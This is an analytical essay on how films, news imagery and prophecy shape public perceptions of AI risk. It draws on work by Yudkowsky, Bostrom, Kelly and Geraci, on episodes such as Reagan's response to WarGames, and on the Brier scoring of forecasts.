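Yudkowsky observes that reporters who mention *The Terminator* usually treat the film as a historical case, something that has happened once and might happen again, rather than as a prophecy. He calls this *generalisation from fictional evidence*.

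Yudkowsky explains it as a mixture of availability and *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number or idea. In the classic anchoring experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of UN member countries were African. The median answer was 25 after the low number and 45 after the high one, although people thought the wheel was random. Anchoring has replicated well, including in a large international project in 2014. Yudkowsky argues that if a single number can bias people's judgment, a whole film should bias it more.

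That is a guess, because a film gives viewers no number to start from. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2006 that there were no experiments specifically on the psychology of existential risk.

He also argues, without relying on psychology, that storytellers choose events for dramatic reasons and have to commit to one version of each, whereas a forecaster can say "I don't know" or give a range. Someone who starts from a film plot therefore skips the hardest part of forecasting, which is narrowing down what could happen. A plot with ten yes-or-no details describes one of 1,024 possible futures. Discussing that future before the other 1,023 would require evidence, which a screenwriter's choice does not provide.

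This argument applies even to people who don't believe anything they see on screen. Someone who correctly concludes that AI won't be like *The Matrix* has still learned almost nothing about the possible futures that films haven't depicted.

### Good stories and dull disasters

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *good-story bias*, the tendency to judge futures plausible because they would make good stories. He suggests that if films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people would overestimate the chance of entertaining events, such as human heroes defeating an invasion of robot warriors. They would underestimate the chance that humanity suddenly dies out with no warning and no heroes, because that would make a dull film.

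Bostrom concludes that people who suspect they have this bias should consider boring possibilities more likely and dramatic ones less likely. This correction might raise their estimate of overall existential risk if many of the most serious dangers make poor stories.

Some films do end with human extinction, including *On the Beach* and *Don't Look Up*, but their characters have time to see it coming. The argument's weak point is Bostrom's supposition about what shapes people's judgment. He acknowledges that it is a supposition and calls the data on biased estimates of risk ambiguous. Pachur's results make his supposition more doubtful, at least for ordinary causes of death, because people did not consistently overestimate the dramatic ones.

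Good-story bias can make a sudden AI disaster seem far-fetched because nobody has made a memorable film about one. Even a strong bias, though, would not be evidence that such a disaster is likely. A forecaster would still need evidence about how fast AI systems could act and what could stop them.

### Fiction as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of fiction reply that it can suggest possibilities for people to investigate. This matters most for dangers without precedent. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study of flood plains in which managers seemed to treat recent floods as the worst they needed to worry about. Relying on memory limits people in the same way with AI, but a story can at least make them consider something that has never happened.

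Yudkowsky himself has defended reading science fiction, arguing that people who have read about a hundred different futures are less likely to assume that the real one will be the present with jetpacks. Someone who knows only *The Terminator* gets little of this benefit, because it depends on variety.

A useful hypothesis also has to lead to a question that someone can answer without the film. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* suggests that a machine in charge of nuclear missiles could blackmail its makers. An analyst can then ask which military systems can launch a weapon without human approval.

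Defenders also say that viewers discount what they watch. Pachur's findings support this, as do the interviews in Budapest, where most students doubted that films were a reliable guide. But the same students used films to describe bad futures. Discounting is therefore a good answer to the claim that films make people think disaster is likely, but it does little to answer Yudkowsky's claim that films determine which disasters people discuss.

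### When a real danger sounds like a film

A film can also make a real danger seem silly. Someone hears that AI could wipe out humanity, thinks of *The Terminator*, remembers that it is fiction and dismisses the warning as fiction too. If they had forgotten that the memory came from a film, it could have made the disaster seem likely.

Yudkowsky thinks people reason differently about human extinction, whatever its cause, because the phrase "end of the world" reminds them of myths, prophecies and novels. He says people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris discuss the end of humanity calmly, as if it belonged to a "separate magisterium". He notes that this is only his own anecdotal observation.

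Dismissing a danger because it has appeared in a film is poor reasoning. A film is very weak evidence of whether a danger is real, and it would count against the danger only if film-makers chose imaginary dangers more often than real ones. They have made films about nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid strikes, which are all real dangers. Yudkowsky points out that a critic may reasonably call a novel about an asteroid melodramatic, but estimating the probability of an impact requires studying astronomy and the historical record.

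The origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. A fear of AI that rests only on a film adds no evidence, and listeners are right to ignore it. Heffernan makes a charge of this kind when she traces the idea of AI as an existential risk to fiction. But if readers can check the steps of an argument, its strength depends on those steps, even if its author got the idea from a film.

The good-story bias would make people overestimate the chance of a robot revolt, while dismissal by resemblance would make them underestimate it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the listener and on how recently someone has reminded them of a film with that plot. A gradual loss of control resembles no famous film, so it is harder to ridicule, but listeners also have no ready image to help them remember it.

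## How film images enter news, campaigns and government

People who saw *The Terminator* years ago may not think of it again until a news photograph, a campaigner or an official reminds them of it. Newsrooms use robot pictures mainly because they have few other images to choose from. Campaigners and officials mention films because their listeners already know them, and some do it to make their opponents look foolish. Journalists also say that two American presidents acted on a danger from computers after watching a film, and both stories are partly true.

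### Robot pictures on software stories

The Future of Life Institute complained that every article in the early coverage of its work had a Terminator in it. The institute wanted to discuss a danger that doesn't require malice, but editors illustrated it with a malicious machine. Javorsky told Scientific American that people imagine a powerful AI as a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", whereas real systems have no malice.

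Editors have practical reasons for using film-like images of AI. In the Reuters Institute's *What’s wrong with the robots?*, Maggie Mustaklem, a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, says most newsrooms presumably rely on stock photo libraries, which offer blue brains, cyborgs and robots touching screens of code. Software is hard to photograph. Writers know what the AI in their stories does, but they are usually on deadline and seldom choose the pictures, because a separate department handles them. Marina Adami, who interviewed Mustaklem, admits she has used such images too.

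The pictures have hardly changed in decades. Mustaklem has found similar ones in late-1990s graphics from MIT's AI laboratories. Image generators may keep these pictures in use, since they are trained on the same images. When Adami asked ChatGPT for a picture of recent developments in AI, it produced a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens. The nonprofit Better Images of AI commissions free alternatives, but Mustaklem could not find one that suited a healthcare client.

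*Generative AI models generate AI hype* criticizes these pictures because most articles that use them are about finding patterns in data, and readers who don't know how AI works rely on the picture to understand the text. AIhub describes stock images used for debates about autonomous weapons, in which metallic humanoids with angry faces march in ranks or press nuclear buttons.

Robots are less common in the news than these complaints suggest, at least in Germany's quality press. In six national newspapers and magazines, robots made up 16% of the things pictured with AI articles in 2019, and 7% in the year after ChatGPT's release. People, usually the ones the article was about, made up 44% and then 45%. But the papers printed more than four times as many AI pictures in the second period, so the number of robots roughly doubled, from about 35 to about 70. Readers could easily have noticed this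 increase even though robots made up a smaller share of the pictured items.

### The tone of AI news

Content analyses, in which researchers code large numbers of articles for tone and subject, mostly contradict technologists' frequent complaint that the press is obsessed with killer robots. Nielsen reviews this research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. In a 2018 study of British news, nearly 60% of articles about AI concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies from various countries and found largely positive evaluations of AI and a focus on economics. Nielsen accepts that some articles carry a Terminator still and dwell on extinction, but they do not dominate the coverage.

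*Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?* (Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen, 2024) analysed articles on AI and automation in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1985 to 2020 and found more optimism than pessimism over time. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a shift in *New York Times* coverage from largely optimistic to more critical between 1986 and 2016. These findings are compatible because coverage can become more critical while remaining more optimistic than pessimistic overall.

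North American news is more negative than news elsewhere, both about AI and about other subjects. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to judge the tone of each article and state its moral, the lesson a reader would take from it. They did the same for 4,000 articles from the same search that were not mainly about AI.

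| Estimated chance that an article is negative | Articles about AI | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33% | 41% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 13–15% | 15–25% |

North American journalists treated AI more gently than the other subjects in the sample, but their AI articles were still 15 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to carry a cautionary moral, such as one about risk or regulation. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap shrank to 5 points, and they conclude that most of the caution reflects a general habit of negative reporting.

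That adjustment probably removes too much. The same models judged both tone and moral, and they would tend to judge a story negative just because its moral is "be careful". The comparison in the table avoids this problem, but its "other articles" are an odd sample because they all came from a search for "AI" that also returned stories about Air India. The other regions are not a neutral standard either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a study of state-aligned Chinese media that found plenty of national pride and almost no mention of risk.

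The most negative AI stories in North America were about politics, followed by those about media, entertainment and law. Stories about healthcare and finance were more positive. These findings don't suggest that *The Terminator* dominates press coverage of AI. However, the studies measured tone and lessons and did not count references to films, and a positive article about a new product can still have a picture of a robot at the top.

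Reporters also compare AI to real dangers. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of three newspapers, one each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, between June 2020 and September 2023. All three often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. They tended to present AI as unavoidable while leaving open where it would lead. Magalhães argues that this served the big technology companies, because it made it harder for people to resist the way AI is being introduced.

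### Hollywood as prophet

In 2026 some journalists credited films with foresight as well as using them as illustration. In July the Associated Press sent its clients a list of films about AI, which ABC News published as *AI might be watching you* (2026). It opens by saying that AI is metaphorically taking over the world, "for now, at least", and calls *The Terminator* "the prophecy of Arnold". It quotes the film's director, James Cameron: "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen." The list presents this quote as recent but links to a 2023 article. In September NPR broadcast a discussion by Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*, under a headline saying that the AI apocalypse "feels closer than ever" and that Hollywood "saw it coming".

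Yudkowsky had complained twenty years earlier that reporters treated *The Terminator* as something that had already happened. Treating it as a prophecy is a different mistake that is easier to expose, because *Terminator 2* dates the machines' attack to 29 August 1997 and no such attack took place.

The bigger problem is selection, because film-makers have imagined dozens of AIs and anyone looking back in 2026 will find a few that match the news. According to the ABC News list, *Blade Runner* (1982) gave the year 2019 video calls and smart homes, but also flying cars and analogue Polaroid photographs. The list also includes a ship's computer that murders astronauts and an army of robots that a family's dog short-circuits. To show that Hollywood predicted AI, a journalist would have to choose the films before knowing what happened and count the ones that were wrong.

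### How famous warnings spread concern

Films had shown murderous computers for decades before many people on social media linked AI with danger. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (Neri and Cozman, 2020) used Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find out when that link became common. It applied the theory of *social amplification of risk*, which holds that people and institutions pass on signals about a danger and can make it seem larger or smaller than the direct harm would suggest. According to the theory, their reactions then have further effects, such as new laws.

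In the Twitter data, the risk of AI came to mean mostly existential risk, an idea that became popular after the last quarter of 2014. No AI disaster had happened that autumn, and Neri and Cozman attribute the change to public statements by experts. In October Elon Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Real accidents with automated systems had caused much less alarm about existential risk. Automated trading had worsened the "flash crash" in American share prices in May 2010, for example, but few people took that as a sign that machines might cause human extinction.

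The word "expert" fits some of these speakers only loosely, since Hawking was a physicist and Musk a businessman. Their fame may explain the idea's spread better than their knowledge does. The evidence for cause and effect rests mostly on timing. Neri and Cozman acknowledge that tracing how the idea spread would take a network analysis, which they did not do. Twitter users are also not the general public, and the data end well before the break-ins of 2026, when reporters had real incidents to write about.

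Films still played a part in the experts' campaign. In May 2014 Hawking and three other scientists, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, published a warning in the *Independent* that used *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas, as a topical opening. They expected readers to dismiss highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction, and wrote that this would be a mistake.

### The campaign against "killer robots"

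The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition opposed to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. The political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading activists and observed the campaign's main events. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter, 2016) found that fiction was not the activists' main inspiration, but that references to films made it easier for opposed groups to talk to each other.

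Activists had to persuade diplomats, soldiers and the public, who already had the films in mind, to take a strange-sounding subject seriously. The disarmament campaigner Marc Garlasco called science fiction "the elephant in the room" and recommended mentioning it early, then turning to the real world. The campaign sometimes brought up science fiction publicly. In 2014 its coordinator, Mary Wareham, published "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on the campaign's website.

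Opponents used the films too. In a blog post about the dispute, Carpenter describes how Nils Melzer, a security expert, opened a talk with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Ronald Arkin, a professor who defends autonomous weapons, accused the coalition of "pathos" and "hype", and a *Forbes* writer accused it of scaremongering with Hollywood characters. People can therefore mention a film to discredit a warning, so counting every film reference as a sign of fear would misrepresent this debate.

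Activists who want governments to take them seriously have a reason to deny that films inspired them, so their word alone is not conclusive. Carpenter's observations of how they behaved at meetings provide further evidence. But neither the activists' statements nor her observations show whether the campaign's name changed what the public thought. Carpenter and a colleague tested this directly in a survey experiment, described in Good Authority.

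### Terminators at the Pentagon

American defence officials have used *The Terminator* to explain their worries. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) collects examples. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for the problem of knowing what was in the mind of a machine that could kill. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, asked what the United States should do "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines decided faster than people, even if they decided badly.

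Work's question adds a rival country with its own Terminators, an element barely present in the films. The films' lesson is that nobody should build Skynet, but the danger in Work's version is that somebody else builds it first, which can be an argument for building faster. Knowing which film an official mentioned therefore tells us little about the policy they want.

Reynolds worries that such talk encourages an arms race and distracts from duller uses of AI that already affect who gets killed, such as software that sorts data and suggests targets. This is plausible, but the only evidence is speeches, which show that officials use films to explain themselves but not that films changed any decision. Other officials mention science fiction only to reject the comparison. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, for example, told Congress that people had to believe military AI was "real and not just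 science fiction".

The best-known film title in defence policy is "Star Wars", the name opponents gave Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative to make it sound like fantasy. The initiative was a plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, and it went ahead even though the name stuck.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

The strongest case of a film affecting policy also comes from the Reagan years. In the usual account, given by ABC News, Reagan watched *WarGames* the week it came out, asked military leaders how realistic it was, and learned that it was not far-fetched, which led to early protections for government computers.

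The story comes largely from *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar by the journalist Fred Kaplan. Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983 and a few days later asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into military computers as in the film. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a national policy for protecting government computers and gave the National Security Agency a leading role in it.

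The question to Vessey is the best evidence, because it connects the film to an official inquiry. The connection between the inquiry and the directive is weaker, because fifteen months passed between them and other events may also have influenced the directive. In the summer of 1983, the FBI caught young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and a New York cancer hospital. Congress held hearings that autumn, one of which opened with a clip from *WarGames*. Officials might well have written a similar directive without the film, though perhaps later.

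The film's screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had been warning specialists about the security of networked computers since 1967. The film brought the same concern to a president, who then asked specialists about it. The story suggested a question and someone who knew the facts answered it, which is close to how defenders of fiction recommend using it.

The case provides little evidence about fear of AI, because Directive 145 dealt with unauthorized access to computers. It did not address the film's other danger, a machine that cannot tell a game from a war.

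### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Forty years later, journalists told a similar story about Joe Biden. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful systems to give the government their safety test results. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about.

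Reed's remark was an aide's joke about a president who was already worried, and the dates offer little evidence that the film prompted the executive order. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July. Nine days later, the White House announced voluntary safety promises by seven AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order. Biden's staff had been meeting the heads of AI companies since the spring. Reed said Biden had also been alarmed by, among other things, fake pictures of himself and software that can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech.

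Much of the order dealt with matters that the film hardly touches, such as discrimination and the labelling of AI-made content. Unlike Reagan, Biden is not known to have asked anyone to investigate what he had seen. The film may have strengthened his concern, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Reporters still had a good reason to mention it, because a president watching Tom Cruise fight an AI makes a more entertaining story than the order's reporting requirements.

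### Who gains from the familiar picture

Studios have an obvious reason to reuse famous titles. Six Terminator films came out between 1984 and 2019, each promoted with trailers, interviews and photographs. News agencies keep the photographs. The picture at the top of the ABC News list shows Arnold Schwarzenegger beside a robot at Cannes in May 2003, promoting *Terminator 3*. It was still in use 23 years later, giving the studio free publicity.

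A familiar film image saves an editor time and lets readers see at a glance that the story is about AI. Even critics of such images find them hard to avoid. Reynolds's article on the risks of Terminator rhetoric, for example, appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with a photograph of a Terminator skeleton.

AI companies dislike coverage about killer robots, as Nielsen notes, but they can profit when images like the Terminator make AI seem able to do almost anything. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that strong claims about human-like AI make good sales pitches, and that images of robots threatening mankind make those claims easier to believe.

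Academic researchers face a milder version of the same temptation. So many people now submit papers on AI that a researcher may have to overstate a result to get noticed. Altmeyer and colleagues cite a 2023 paper that spread widely on social media with the claim that language models had learned literal maps of the world. The researchers made the claim more cautious after criticism. Altmeyer and colleagues then recovered a rough world map from an untrained network. They had put noisy coordinates into the data themselves, so this does not refute the original paper, but it shows how easy it is to produce an impressive picture.

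Groups that warn about AI also need to hold people's attention, and some now pay for stories of their own. The Future of Life Institute runs a competition for descriptions of good futures with AI, and helped to organise a contest for television scripts that show AI used fairly. "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," Javorsky told Scientific American. The winning script in the first contest begins with a murder in a town where AI serves everyone's needs equally well.

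## Why people turn to prophecy

People who believe a prophecy think they know what will happen and when, while readers of an expert scenario get assumptions, ranges and the names of people who disagree. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, told her followers that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue them the day before. She said she had learned this through messages from space, some from a being who claimed to be Jesus. Three psychologists infiltrated her group and made it the best-known case of a failed prophecy. Kelly (2025) later examined their notes in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*.

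Martin attached no probability to the flood, so her followers did not have to consider how likely it was. They knew from the date when to be ready, and they prepared by practising a password and removing all metal from their clothes. They had only to trust Martin, not judge an argument. The prophecy also had a moral meaning, because it separated the chosen from everyone else. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her main followers, told some visiting teenagers that only 144,000 people would be saved, a number he called "pretty select".

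Prophecy gives catastrophe a moral meaning that scenario writers find especially hard to match. Geraci (2010) explains in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses promised that God would soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer. For a believer, the catastrophe is a form of justice. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, good and bad people alike die because they are in the way.

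### A comic book and 100,000 missing tourists

In 1999 the Japanese artist Ryo Tatsuki published *The Future I Saw*, a comic based on her dreams. Small print on the cover warned of a major catastrophe in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami killed thousands of people in north-eastern Japan. A new edition in 2021 included the line "The real catastrophe will come in July 2025". Asia News Network's *Manga ‘predicts’ disaster in Japan, deterring Hong Kong travelers* reports that prominent feng shui masters in Hong Kong drew attention to the prediction, which spread quickly online from early 2025. Some readers settled on 5 July. Dawn's *Manga doomsday prediction spooks tourists to Japan* (2025) reports that Tatsuki denied meaning that day and said she was "not a prophet".

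The number of visitors to Japan from Hong Kong fell 36.9% in July 2025, from 279,069 a year earlier to 176,000, while arrivals from all countries rose 4.4% (Japan National Tourism Organization, *Number of visitor arrivals to Japan in July 2025*, 2025). The fall from Hong Kong in June was similar, at 33.4%, and the tourism board linked it to the rumours, according to Al Arabiya (2025).

The prophecy probably explains only part of the fall in July. Free Malaysia Today's *Japan’s tourism arrivals hit July record despite weather disruption, quake fears* (2025) reports that the board also blamed typhoons for disrupting flights. Airlines had already cut services because of low demand, which left fewer seats for people who did not believe the rumour. But arrivals from Hong Kong rose by nearly 55% in July 2026 to about 272,000, almost the 2024 level, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong tourist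 arrivals in Japan surge by nearly 55pc in July*. We would expect such a recovery if a temporary scare had caused much of the drop.

Two more dramatic figures are less useful. Metropolis' *Will There Be a Giant Natural Disaster in Japan This July?* reports that bookings for late June and early July fell by as much as 83%, but that covers only the most feared weeks. TTG Asia's *Japan faces tourism fallout amid viral quake prophecy* (2025) cites a think tank's estimate of up to 560 billion yen ($3.9 billion) in economic losses, but the think tank made it before July's visitors were counted.

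The number of cancelled trips does not measure how many people believed the prophecy. One Hong Kong resident told reporters that he might postpone his trip until after September. Someone who gives the prophecy a 1% chance of being right can sensibly do the same, because waiting is only a small inconvenience. Many people had also heard of the prophecy without changing their plans. *Manga-Predicted Megaquake?* describes a June survey in which 49.4% of people in Japan knew of it.

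The prophecy attached a precise date to a real danger. In January 2025 the Japanese government put the chance of a huge earthquake in the Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast, at around 80% over 30 years. If that risk is the same every month, the chance for any one month is about 0.4%. Seismologists cannot predict the date of such an earthquake, and the comic gave them no new information.

### What happens after the date passes

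When nothing happened on 5 July, some people claimed that the disaster would still come within the month, according to Financial News (2025). On 30 July a very large earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula set off tsunami warnings in Japan. Many people then decided that the prophecy referred to all of July, and Daily Sabah quotes one who thought Tatsuki deserved respect "even if the date is not exact". The comic did give the month as July, so this took little reinterpretation. But it showed a massive earthquake and tsunami hitting Japan, and early reports from Japan mentioned no damage.

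Vague wording makes it easier to fit a prophecy to an event. The French astrologer Nostradamus, who died in 1566, wrote hundreds of four-line verses that name few dates or people. In one of them, the sky burns at 45 degrees and fire approaches "the great new city". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, believers applied this verse to New York, which lies at about 41 degrees. The verse fits Naples equally well, since the city's name comes from the Greek for "new city".

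Another verse that spread by email that month described a great thunder in the "City of God" and two brothers torn apart by chaos. Neil Marshall, a Canadian student, had invented it in the 1990s to show how easily people can fit vague lines to events. Someone then added a line about a third great war and dated the verse 1654, almost ninety years after Nostradamus died. "Nostradamus" topped Google's list of the fastest-growing searches of 2001, ahead of "CNN" and "World Trade Center". The ranking is good evidence that people were curious, but some of them were probably checking whether the email was genuine, so it is poor evidence that they believed it.

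People also forget failed predictions. Suppose 1,000 people each publish a prediction of disaster for a randomly chosen month in the next 20 years. There are 240 months, so about four people will name the month of any particular disaster by luck. Those four may become famous, and few people will look up the other 996. Tatsuya Honjo, who heads a Japanese sceptics' association, has pointed out that many of Tatsuki's earlier predictions never came true. Metropolis cites two dates from the cover of her first comic, one in 1994 and one in 1995. If that comic was the 1999 book, both dates had passed before it was published, so they are weak examples of failed predictions.

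The 2012 scare began among believers in a hidden planet called Nibiru, who had expected it to hit the Earth in May 2003. When it did not appear, they moved the date to December 2012, when a cycle of about 5,125 years in the ancient Maya calendar ended. The Maya had not predicted a catastrophe for that day, and one of their inscriptions refers to a date in the year 4772.

Roland Emmerich then based a film on the prophecy, *2012*, which came out in November 2009 and earned about $790 million worldwide. To promote it, the studio set up a website for an invented scientific institute, where visitors could enter a lottery for a place among the survivors. In a 2012 Ipsos poll of more than 16,000 people in 21 countries, 10% agreed that the Maya calendar marked the end of the world that year. The poll cannot show how many of those respondents got the idea from the film, because people were already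 discussing the date before Emmerich made it.

### Does losing control make people believe?

A common explanation is that people who feel they have lost control look for patterns that make the world seem orderly again. Consistent with this, Vernon Padgett and Dale Jorgenson reported in 1982 that German periodicals between the wars printed more about astrology and mysticism when the economy did badly. Giora Keinan studied Israelis during the 1991 Gulf War and found more magical thinking in areas under missile attack than elsewhere. The difference was larger among people who disliked ambiguity.

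Wars and depressions change many things besides people's sense of control, so psychologists tried to isolate its effect in the laboratory. In 2008 Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky made some people feel powerless, for instance by giving them feedback that had nothing to do with their answers. Those people were more likely to see objects in grainy pictures that contained none. But in 2018 Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder reported a series of experiments in which lowering people's sense of control had no such effect.

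The explanation is therefore plausible for real crises, but the laboratory evidence for its mechanism is weak. It would easily apply to AI, since most people have very little influence over how companies develop it, though none of these studies tested this. Seeing shapes in a grainy picture is also very different from believing a prediction about the end of the world.

### The flood that did not come

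Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, the psychologists who joined Martin's group, published *When Prophecy Fails* in 1956. In their account, the group had made little effort to find converts before the predicted flood. When neither the saucers nor the flood arrived, Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. The believers then called the newspapers and began to recruit. The psychologists attributed this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. People who have given up a great deal for a belief find it hard to admit a mistake, and each new convert reassures them.

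The notes that Kelly studied contradict much of this. Martin and her followers had recruited for months, through magazine articles, letters to editors and talks with local teenagers. Riecken himself wrote on 18 December, three days before the flood was due, that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". The published book also interprets similar events differently. When a cemetery-plot salesman called in early December, Martin and a follower taught him their beliefs for over an hour, but the psychologists treated this as part of a period of little recruiting. When an air force sergeant got similar treatment on 18 December, after the saucers had missed an appointment, the psychologists presented it as a sign of how hard the group was now working to win converts.

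The psychologists also influenced what they were studying. The group regarded Riecken as a spiritual figure and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He soon came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing the message about the world's reprieve. Without Riecken, that message, the most famous part of the story, might never have been written.

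Kelly is less convincing about what Martin believed afterwards. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly counts Martin's remark as recanting, but reinterpreting a failed physical rescue as a spiritual one is also a way of saving a prophecy. The historian Aaron Gulyas, interviewed in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how the leaders' commitment to UFOs deepened.

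Both can be right. The flood prophecy did not last, since the group broke up and 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings neither describe nor defend it. But she kept believing in messages from space and found new followers for that belief.

Scholars of religion have often argued that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) replies that these scholars mostly study surviving groups, because collapsed groups are harder to find. Even in the published case studies, the most common outcome is that the group dies. Groups do better when their prophecy rests on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on one person's revelations.

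Gulyas does not think the flaws in the book do much to weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance, which psychologists have mostly studied in the laboratory. The theory predicts that people who feel free to choose whether to argue against their own views will change their minds more than people who have no choice, but a large laboratory replication published in 2024 did not find this effect.

Dissonance may matter little for prophecies that circulate among the general public. A prophecy can last for centuries among people who have risked nothing on it. Laughead lost his job for promoting Martin's teachings and had to face the fact that nothing had happened, but someone who put off a holiday in Japan lost very little and never had to decide whether the comic was wrong.

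### The charge that AI predictions are prophecy

Geraci, a scholar of religion, was the first to argue in detail that predictions about AI resemble religious apocalypticism. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) lists three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: people feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. Geraci finds all three in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both writers complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. They predict that machines will soon become far more intelligent than people, and that people will then copy their minds into computers and live for ever. They also expect future minds to bring back the dead as simulations.

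Geraci worries that religious themes give the predictions unearned authority and influence which research gets funded, though he does not claim that the themes make the predictions false. He also points out that the themes vary with culture. In Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist traditions allow objects to be sacred, popular books about robots lack this story of escape from the body.

Geraci wrote mainly about promises, but *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) extends the charge to warnings. Thelot describes a sequence common to end-times stories: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a period of suffering, a moment when humanity could perish, a rescue and a paradise. In the AI version, job losses are the suffering, misaligned superintelligence is the mortal danger, and the researchers who solve alignment are the rescuers. Thelot concludes that AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression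 of "repressed ancient anxieties". Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain, makes a similar comparison in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, where he finds digital gods and threats of damnation.

Thelot's conclusion does not follow, because the sequence also fits real dangers. One of Thelot's own examples of a rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid. The match with AI also comes partly from combining the optimists' paradise with the pessimists' disaster. The most worried researchers expect no paradise after the disaster. Unlike apocalyptic writers, they also think people can prevent it, which is why some of them are asking for a pause.

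Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected the world to end. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who announces a date on personal authority, but it is poor evidence about whether the world can end, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz raises a different objection in *Prophecy*, a history of prediction from ancient oracles to AI. She argues that forecasts are rarely neutral and help to shape the future they describe, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction*. An investor who hears that superintelligence is inevitable may fund the company that builds it. The objection applies even to honest forecasters with good methods, so a good track record does not answer it.

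### Scoring a 70% forecast

The best reply to Thelot is that anyone can score a proper forecast. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a particular test by the end of the year, and no system does. The Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, is then:

(0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. If a system had passed, the score would have been (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Someone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time, so 0.49 is a bad result for one question. But a good forecaster should expect some results like it. If seven out of ten forecasts of 70% come true, the average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21, which is better than 0.25.

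A prophecy has no Brier score because the calculation requires a probability and an event defined in advance. Tatsuki's line about July 2025 had neither, so people could choose the event after they knew what had happened. A reader could treat the line as certain and take it to mean a disaster in Japan on 5 July, which gives the worst score, 1. After the Kamchatka earthquake, the same reader could decide that it meant a large earthquake anywhere in the Pacific that month, which gives a perfect score of 0.

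Forecasters also move their dates, as the AI Futures Project has done several times. But they can announce and explain a change before the old date arrives, and the earlier forecast stays on record for anyone to score.

Even Kurzweil made claims that people could check. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had volunteers assess the predictions in one of his books and found them surprisingly good. But Kurzweil's assessment of his own record was very inaccurate, so someone other than the forecaster should score the predictions.

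### Where AI forecasts fall short

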